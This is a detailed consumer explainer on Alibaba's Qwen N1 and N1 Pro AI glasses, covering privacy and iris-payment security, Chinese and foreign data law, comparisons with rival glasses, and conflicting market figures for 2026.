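Greyscale saves power, but it doesn't make people anonymous. A face is recognisable in black and white if the picture is sharp enough, and the resolution of these frames is unpublished. The protection comes from the glasses not keeping the frames, and a wearer has to take that on trust.

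The system also misjudges situations. DoNews noted that it can recognise a meeting room but can't tell a meeting from a chat. If automatic notes are switched on, the glasses could record the chat.

### Health readings

According to RFID世界网, the N1 Pro reports heart-rate variability (the small differences in time between beats) as well as basic readings from its pulse and temperature sensors. With the wearer's permission, Alibaba's health model interprets long-term trends together with activity and exercise habits. This requires a history of past readings, but the launch reports don't say whether that history is stored on the phone or on a server.

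Another function estimates stress and mood and generates music to match. A log of someone's moods can be more sensitive than a log of their pulse, though an owner might not think of it as health data.

Eye data may end up in the same history. 李 (2025) reported that at the launch of the first glasses in November 2025, Alibaba vice president Wu Jia said future sensors for eye movement, heart rate and blood oxygen could together support health services, once the user had authorised it. Qwen's later example of detecting tired eyes from gaze and blinking fits this plan. An owner who deletes the pulse readings should check whether the eye data is deleted too.

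Another question is whether Alibaba can use the data to train AI models. A notice for Quark's AI service, which includes a health assistant, allows Alibaba to train models on users' questions and behaviour after removing anything that identifies them. Users who object have to contact the company. The notice doesn't cover the glasses, but the policy for the glasses should answer the same question.

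### Qwen's limits, and people who never agreed

According to DoNews, Qwen responds to such concerns with three limits. Sensing is separate from recording. Proactive services need the user's permission, so the glasses read travel bookings only if the user has granted access and record sound only if the user has turned on note-taking. For important actions, such as sending a message or paying, the glasses prepare the options and the user makes the final decision.

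These limits are sensible for the wearer, but sensing and recording are not fully separate, because sensing can start a recording. If someone set up meeting notes weeks ago, the glasses can begin recording when that person walks into a room, without a new command. An optional album function also captures scenes such as breakfast, a cat or a sunset and turns them into comic-style pictures.

The wearer's permission also doesn't cover the other people in the room. DoNews raised the concern that colleagues would be uncomfortable knowing that the glasses can register which of them the wearer is looking at. Hurley (2025) warned in *AR glasses blur the lines* that social rules about recording become harder to enforce once a million people wear such glasses. Makers shipped 2.46 million pairs of smart glasses in China in 2025, according to the research firm IDC.

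The signals that smart glasses give during ordinary filming do not reliably warn people nearby. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported that a passenger used Rokid glasses to secretly film the cabin crew on a Spring Airlines flight in June 2026, and that the video appeared in Rokid's user forum. Many glasses have a light that comes on during filming, but Workers' Daily (工人日报) found online shops selling stickers that cover the light and leave the lens clear. The stickers cost a few yuan, and one listing had sold 6,000. It is not known whether any light on the N1 models comes on during greyscale sensing.

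### What Chinese law requires

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats biometric, health, financial-account and location data as sensitive. A company may process such data only if it has a specific purpose and sufficient need, and protects the data strictly. It must also ask for consent to this separately from any general agreement. Users can withdraw consent, and the company must then delete the data. It cannot refuse the product to someone who declines, unless the product needs the data to work. An owner who declines the iris check should therefore still have a working camera and assistant.

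The law does not specifically mention gaze, but Lu Yutong, a law lecturer at Renmin University of China, told Workers' Daily that gaze tracks and voiceprints both count as sensitive data. This is a reasonable reading, because the legal definition covers any data whose misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or safety. Lu also criticised glasses makers for agreements that don't let users share one kind of data and refuse to share another. Qwen's terms for phone calls have this problem on a small scale, since a single tick covers voice data, contacts and phone permissions.

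Face recognition rules that took effect on 1 June 2025 require devices to store face data locally and not send it over the internet, unless the person gives separate consent or another law allows it. Face recognition also can't be the only way to verify someone if another method does the same job. The rules define face data as biometric information about facial features and don't mention the iris, so they probably don't cover an iris template. This would be less clear if the N1 Pro's software also used the skin and lashes around the eye, as some recent methods do.

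An older national standard, GB/T 35273 (revised in 2020), does name the iris. It recommends that companies avoid storing original biometric images. They can instead store only a summary, check identity on the device that took the picture, or delete the picture after the check. The standard is voluntary, but it is a good benchmark for an owner judging the N1 Pro.

The Personal Information Protection Law exempts individuals who handle data for personal or family purposes, so it rarely applies to the wearer, and people nearby have to rely mostly on other laws. Under the Civil Code, secretly filming someone's likeness or private activities can infringe their rights even in a public place, Lu said, but victims often find out only after the video has spread. The maker can also be liable if it leaks data and cannot show that it was not at fault, or if a design defect, such as a recording light that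 is easy to disable, causes harm.

The main 2026 document specifically on AI glasses is a voluntary pact, drafted with guidance from the industry ministry. Ten companies, including Huawei, ZTE and RayNeo, signed it in June, promising data security, respect for privacy and open algorithms. In August, Lu was still calling for detailed official standards on data permissions, recording signals and encryption.

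According to 钛媒体, when Ant released its upgraded GPASS in September, it also announced that it was working on evaluation standards with the Tel laboratory of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. The short announcement gave no test criteria and did not mention the N1 Pro. The state laboratory's involvement is welcome, but Ant should publish the criteria and results because it is helping to set the test for its own platform.

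### If the Pro went on sale in the EU or Illinois

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats biometric data used to identify a person as a special category. For a consumer product like this, Alibaba would in practice need the owner's explicit consent and would have to offer a genuine alternative. It would also have to assess the risks beforehand and put legal safeguards in place if it sent the data to China. The EU also exempts personal and household use, but its top court ruled in 2014 that a home security camera covering a public street fell outside the exemption. Using the glasses' camera on the street all day could raise the same issue.

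Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers iris scans. A company must tell the person in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be electronic. It must publish a deletion schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

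Whether that act applies could depend on where the iris template is stored. In 2022, an Illinois appeals court dismissed a case over Apple's fingerprint and face recognition because the data stayed on users' own devices, so Apple neither possessed nor collected it. Alibaba could make the same argument if the N1 Pro keeps the template on the glasses, but a copy on Alibaba's servers would make it very hard.

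### Why a leaked template is hard to replace

People can change a leaked password, but they have only two irises, and both stay largely the same for decades. Storing a template instead of a photograph offers limited protection, because in 2013 Javier Galbally and colleagues showed how to use stolen iris codes to construct artificial iris images that matching software accepted. A thief would still have to get such an image past the camera and the liveness check, or bypass both and send it directly to the matching software.

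Revocable templates reduce the damage by scrambling the code before storing it. In the simplest version, the system combines the code C with a random key K and stores T = C ⊕ K, where ⊕ again marks the bits that differ. It scrambles each new code C′ with the same key. The key then cancels out:

(C′ ⊕ K) ⊕ (C ⊕ K) = C′ ⊕ C

For example, if the enrolled code is 11000100, a new code is 11000110 and the key is 10010011, the scrambled versions of the two codes are 01010111 and 01010101. They differ in one place, just as the originals do, so matching works as well as before. If the stored version leaks, the owner enrols again with a new key and the old version becomes useless. Two companies with different keys also can't link their records of the same person.

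The weakness is the key. A thief who steals both T and K recovers the original code at once. Stronger schemes throw information away so that nobody can fully reverse them, but this costs accuracy. Suppose a system stores only whether the two bits in each pair are equal. If a share d of the owner's bits has changed since enrolment, the share of pairs that give a different answer is

2d(1 − d)

With d at 22 percent, this is 34 percent, while for strangers it stays at 50 percent, so the gap between owner and stranger shrinks from 28 points to 16. With half as many values to compare, a false match rate of one in a million would also need a threshold of about 29 percent, and the system would refuse the owner most of the time. Practical schemes lose less accuracy than this crude one, but designers have to measure how much.

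The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 aims for stored templates that are hard to reverse, replaceable, and impossible to link across systems. Neither Qwen nor Ant has said whether the iris check meets these aims. Even a good scheme protects only the template, so it wouldn't help if the original pictures of the eye leaked.

### Questions to settle before enrolling

- Does the iris template ever leave the glasses, and if so, who holds the copy?
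- Do the glasses delete the original eye pictures after enrolment and after each check?
- How does the owner erase the template, and does unlinking Alipay or resetting the glasses do it?
- Can the owner refuse the iris check and still pay by voice or on the phone?
- Does anyone keep a gaze history, and does it feed advertising, health reports or model training?
- How long do photographs and health readings stay on Alibaba's servers?
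- Does a light come on when the glasses sense their surroundings or start notes by themselves?
- If the template leaks, can Alibaba or Ant cancel it and issue a different one?

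## Choosing between these glasses and their rivals

The N1 Pro suits someone who expects to pay with glasses often and would rather not speak at the till. Someone who mainly wants to take photos and ask questions can buy the standard N1 and save 382 yuan. Anyone who wants to read directions or translations needs a different pair, because neither N1 model has a display. Alipay alone is a weak reason to choose Alibaba's glasses, because it also works on glasses from Huawei, Rokid and RayNeo.

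### What the Pro's extra 382 yuan buys

The two models differ in price by 382 yuan after the launch discounts. For a buyer who can't claim the national subsidy, the gap is about 450 yuan.

Someone who pays by glasses once a day makes 730 payments in two years, so the extra cost per payment is

382 ÷ 730 = 0.52 yuan

The standard N1 also allows payment through Alipay with the phone in a pocket, so the half yuan buys only a silent identity check and probably better protection if someone takes the glasses. That is good value if the check nearly always works for this owner. If it rejects them once or twice a week, they may go back to paying by phone, which would waste the money.

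The iris check is worth nothing to someone who never pays by glasses. For that person, the 382 yuan buys eye tracking and the two health sensors, and the Pro's battery runs for an hour less. Someone who already wears a smartwatch gains little from another pulse reading. Eye tracking is more useful. DoNews gives the example of a museum visitor who doesn't want to talk and blinks to choose which exhibit the glasses explain. A buyer who has no use for that could instead spend 228 yuan on the N1 set with longer battery life and save 154 yuan.

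### Iris check or voice check

RFID世界网 describes iris payment as much safer than a spoken command but gives no error rates for either. The choice therefore depends mostly on where the wearer pays, since noise interferes with voice checks and strong sunlight can interfere with iris checks.

Someone who pays mostly in quiet shops and doesn't mind saying "confirm payment" has little reason to pay more for the iris check.

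### How the rivals compare

| Model | Price in yuan | Display | Weight | Identity check for payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2,218 after discounts | None | About 40 g | No iris check |
| N1 Pro | 2,600 after discounts | None | About 40 g, perhaps more | Iris |
| Huawei AI glasses | From 2,499 before any subsidy | None | 35.5 g | Voice, if the wearer speaks |
| Rokid Glasses | 3,299 at launch in September 2025 | Yes | 49 g | Voice |
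| RayNeo iO | 1,907 after subsidy | Yes, one colour | About 35 g | No payment function announced |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | About 5,684 ($799) | Yes, in one eye | 69 g | No Alipay look-to-pay |

Huawei's glasses are the closest rival. If a shop applies the 15 percent subsidy to their 2,499 yuan price, they cost about 2,124 yuan, 94 less than the N1 and 476 less than the Pro. They are also lighter, at 35.5 grams for the frame, although prescription lenses would add to that.

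Huawei claims 12 hours of mixed use, against nine for the N1 and eight for the Pro. But IT Home lists only nine hours of continuous music for Huawei's pair, so Huawei's mixed use must include a lot of idle time. Alibaba may count differently, so the real gap could be smaller than three hours. The wearer can also swap the battery on the N1 models during the day, which matters more on a long trip than either estimate.

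Meta's models are hard to recommend to someone living in China. Meta has no direct presence on the mainland, according to Omdia's *Global AI glasses shipments reach 8.7 million units* (2026), so a buyer would have to import a pair and do without Alipay. The N1 is hard to recommend to anyone elsewhere, because Alibaba sold it only in China at launch. The N1 has better specifications than Meta's ordinary Ray-Ban glasses, which have no display. According to Skarredghost, it has a 50-megapixel camera and plays music for nine hours, compared with 12 megapixels and six hours for the Ray-Bans. However, megapixel count is a poor guide to picture quality, and Skarredghost finds the Ray-Ban frames more stylish than Alibaba's, an opinion based on an earlier Alibaba pair.

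### With or without a display

Weight and price are weaker reasons to avoid a display than they were a year ago. The RayNeo iO has a display, weighs about as much as Huawei's pair and costs less than the N1. Baidu and the manufacturer Antavic plan to release a 38-gram pair with a display in the right eye in December, at an expected price of 1,699 yuan, according to *双11智能眼镜热度延续，千元级AR眼镜成热点* (王, 2026).

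These cheap pairs focus on translation, note-taking and directions. Liu Chuang, an analyst at the research firm RUNTO, told 王 that makers have given up trying to put every function into one pair. The N1 models fit this pattern, since they have a 4K camera and no display. A parent who wants to film a child from eye level would do better with them, while someone who attends meetings in a foreign language would be better served by a pair that shows subtitles.

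An iris check guards against a thief paying with the glasses, while a display can help the owner notice a wrong amount or payee. No glasses known to be on sale have both. The display may be the more useful protection for an owner who rarely lets the glasses out of their sight.

### Alibaba's services or another company's

The N1 models connect to Taobao, Alipay, the map service Amap and the Qwen app. Someone who uses these every day will find the glasses convenient. But Alibaba's services also work on some other companies' hardware. RayNeo, for instance, added Amap navigation to the iO in November. A buyer can therefore keep using Alipay or Amap with another company's assistant.

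Huawei's glasses use the company's assistant, Xiaoyi, and work with its watches, so they make more sense for someone who already owns Huawei devices.

Outside developers can add to Qwen's glasses through an open platform that Alibaba launched in August. RFID世界网 lists add-ons for people with impaired vision, for sightseeing and for recipes. According to 吕, users can install these "skills" and start them by voice. Skarredghost wrote in October that developers could not yet build their own applications for the glasses, so the platform probably doesn't give them access to some features, including the eye tracking.

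About 95 percent of smart glasses in China sell online, an industry insider told 王, so most buyers can't try a pair on first. Liu also said that many customers return their glasses or stop using them. Anyone buying the Pro for its iris check can best test it by making as many payments as possible, indoors and in sunlight, before the return period ends.

### What Alibaba gains

Song Gang said at the launch that "the goal of Qwen is to become everyone's Personal Agent," as quoted in Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Qwen Deepens Personal Agent Push With New AI Glasses, Earbuds*. A personal agent here is an assistant that knows one user across all their devices and carries out tasks for them. The Qwen app already does this in more than 20 areas, including shopping, travel and work, according to 程 (2026) in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*.

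Phone users decide which company gets their business when they choose an app, whereas glasses users look at something and ask, and the assistant chooses the service. DoNews argues that Alibaba wants control of that choice more than it wants a hit product, and that the hardware is there to attract users while the services make the profit. *2218元的千问眼镜开卖，阿里想抢Meta进不来的窗口* (李, 2026), a commentary, likewise argues that Alibaba doesn't expect to make its money on the hardware. Neither gives the glasses' production cost, but Alibaba's accounts are consistent with the argument.

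From July to September 2026, Alibaba's AI Labs and Applications division had revenue of 4.435 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 10.503 billion, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). The loss was three times that of a year earlier, but smaller than the previous quarter's 13.9 billion. Alibaba blamed spending on AI and the cost of running the Qwen app.

According to Alibaba's filing for the June quarter, the division combines the laboratories that build its AI models, the Qwen consumer business and an office product. The glasses almost certainly belong to it, because Alibaba put its AI hardware into the consumer business in December 2025. Alibaba doesn't publish a separate figure for devices. Its capital spending of 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter went mainly on computing power, so that total can't be used to estimate spending on the glasses.

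Even so, hardware sales can have little effect on the division's accounts. Selling 100,000 pairs of the N1 at 2,218 yuan each would bring in 222 million yuan, which is 5 percent of the division's revenue in that quarter and as much as it loses in two days.

### Where a look can lead

A wearer of the N1 Pro might look at a rice cooker in a shop and ask what it should cost. The glasses identify the cooker, so the wearer doesn't have to type a model number, and the assistant finds it on Taobao for 70 yuan less.

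A wearer who shops through the glasses may not learn that JD.com sells the same item for 90 yuan less. A phone can show twenty offers at once, but an assistant that reads its answer aloud will usually give one or two. The company that picks those offers has far more influence over the sale than one that runs a search page. Alibaba earns money when merchants sell and advertise on Taobao, so it has a reason to favour its own shops. The same applies when a wearer asks where to eat and the answer comes from Alibaba's Amap.

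There is no public evidence that Qwen ranks offers unfairly or sells the first place in a spoken answer, but the temptation to do so will grow if the division has to reduce its losses. Buyers can limit the effect of any bias by asking for prices at a named rival and by checking expensive purchases on a phone. The confirmation before each payment helps only with the decision to buy, because the assistant has already chosen the seller by then.

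### Why the market figures disagree

Reports on the market in 2026 seem to contradict each other. Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, up 127 percent. Counterpoint Research put growth for the same six months at 263 percent (Tang, 2026, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*). IDC found that shipments in China fell by 8 percent in the second quarter, to 611,000.

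The fall in China is the easiest to explain. IDC's "smart glasses" include audio glasses without a camera, and even virtual-reality headsets. 金融界's *IDC报告：2026年第二季度全球智能眼镜增长35.3%* (2026) gives enough shares and growth rates to work out what happened to each type:

| China, second quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 413,000 | 148,000 | −64% |
| Audio and camera | 101,000 | 184,000 | +81% |
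| Glasses with a display, and VR headsets | 150,000 | 279,000 | +86% |
| All | 664,000 | 611,000 | −8% |

Audio-only glasses account for the entire fall. The N1 models belong to the category in the second row, which grew by 81 percent. That is much slower than in the first quarter, when IDC put the growth of camera glasses in China at 513 percent.

China also adds little to the worldwide count, with only 6 percent of shipments in the second half of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Shipments Grew 139 Percent YoY in H2 2025*. Meta's share of AI glasses shipments in the first half of 2026 was more than 80 percent according to Omdia, as reported in Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*, and more than 90 percent according to Counterpoint, as reported in 财联社's *机构：全球AI眼镜上半年出货量同比增长263% Meta出货量占比超90%* (2026).

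The gap between Omdia and Counterpoint is harder to explain. Omdia's growth rate implies about 1.85 million pairs in the first half of 2025. If Counterpoint had counted the same 4.2 million pairs in 2026, its growth rate would imply only 1.16 million a year earlier. The two firms may define AI glasses differently, as their market shares for Meta suggest. Also, because the 2025 figures are low, a small difference in them changes the growth rate a lot.

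Differing definitions may not fully explain the gap between the firms' figures, because the firms also seem to disagree about whether the market has grown or shrunk since last winter. Omdia counted 8.7 million pairs in all of 2025, which leaves about 6.85 million for the second half, so the 4.2 million of early 2026 would be a fall of 39 percent. Counterpoint found a rise of 22 percent over the same period for glasses without a display, which make up 96 percent of its total, according to Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. Omdia may have revised its 2025 figures since. Until that is clear, both growth rates support little more than the statement that the market at least doubled in a year.

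The forecasts look optimistic. Omdia expected more than 15 million pairs in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026). Reaching that total would require almost 11 million in the second half. IDC forecast 4.915 million smart glasses for China, but four quarters at the second quarter's level would total only 2.44 million.

### The third quarter and the November festival

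The research firm CINNO counted sales of 240,000 consumer AI and AR devices in China from July to September, up 10 percent on a year earlier. 观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026) reports that glasses without a display made up only 22 percent of the total, or about 53,000 pairs, and that their weak sales slowed the whole market. Sales of self-contained glasses with a display grew by 116 percent. CINNO's second-quarter total works out at about 231,000, far below IDC's 611,000, so the two firms' figures can't be combined into one series.

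The N1 models therefore entered the worst-performing part of the Chinese market in October. CINNO expected new products and the subsidy to revive it during Double 11, the November shopping festival.

In the first three weeks of the festival's promotions, online shops sold 88,000 smart glasses of all brands for a total of 160 million yuan, or about 1,800 yuan each, according to the market monitor AVC. Glasses priced from 2,000 to 3,499 yuan, the range that includes both N1 models, lost market share. The JD.com figures that 王 reports look stronger, with the value of smart-glasses sales up 150 percent, but they cover only one retailer.

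By early December, there was no public sales figure for the N1 or the N1 Pro, and Alibaba had not announced a target. AVC counted 88,000 online sales across hundreds of brands in those three weeks, so online sales of the two models must have been well below that.

### Did Qwen lead the Chinese market?

Several reports, including RFID世界网's, repeat the claim that Qwen sold more AI glasses in China than any other brand from January to May 2026. The claim comes from the consultancy 华信人信息咨询 (Huaxinren), according to 快科技's *行业最强！千问AI眼镜斩获1-5月全国销量第一* (2026). The article gives Qwen's rank across all sales channels but not the number of pairs sold, its market share or a definition of AI glasses. No fuller figures from the consultancy are publicly known, so readers can't check the claim at its source.

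AVC's data make the claim plausible for online shops in the spring. In March and April, Qwen's glasses, including those under the Quark name, took 30.4 percent of online revenue, the largest share of any brand. But the data cover only two of the five months, and they measure revenue instead of pairs sold, which favours a brand with expensive models.

The claim is also weak evidence about the current market. Huawei launched its glasses only in April, so they had at most two months to affect the ranking, and the N1 models were not yet on sale.
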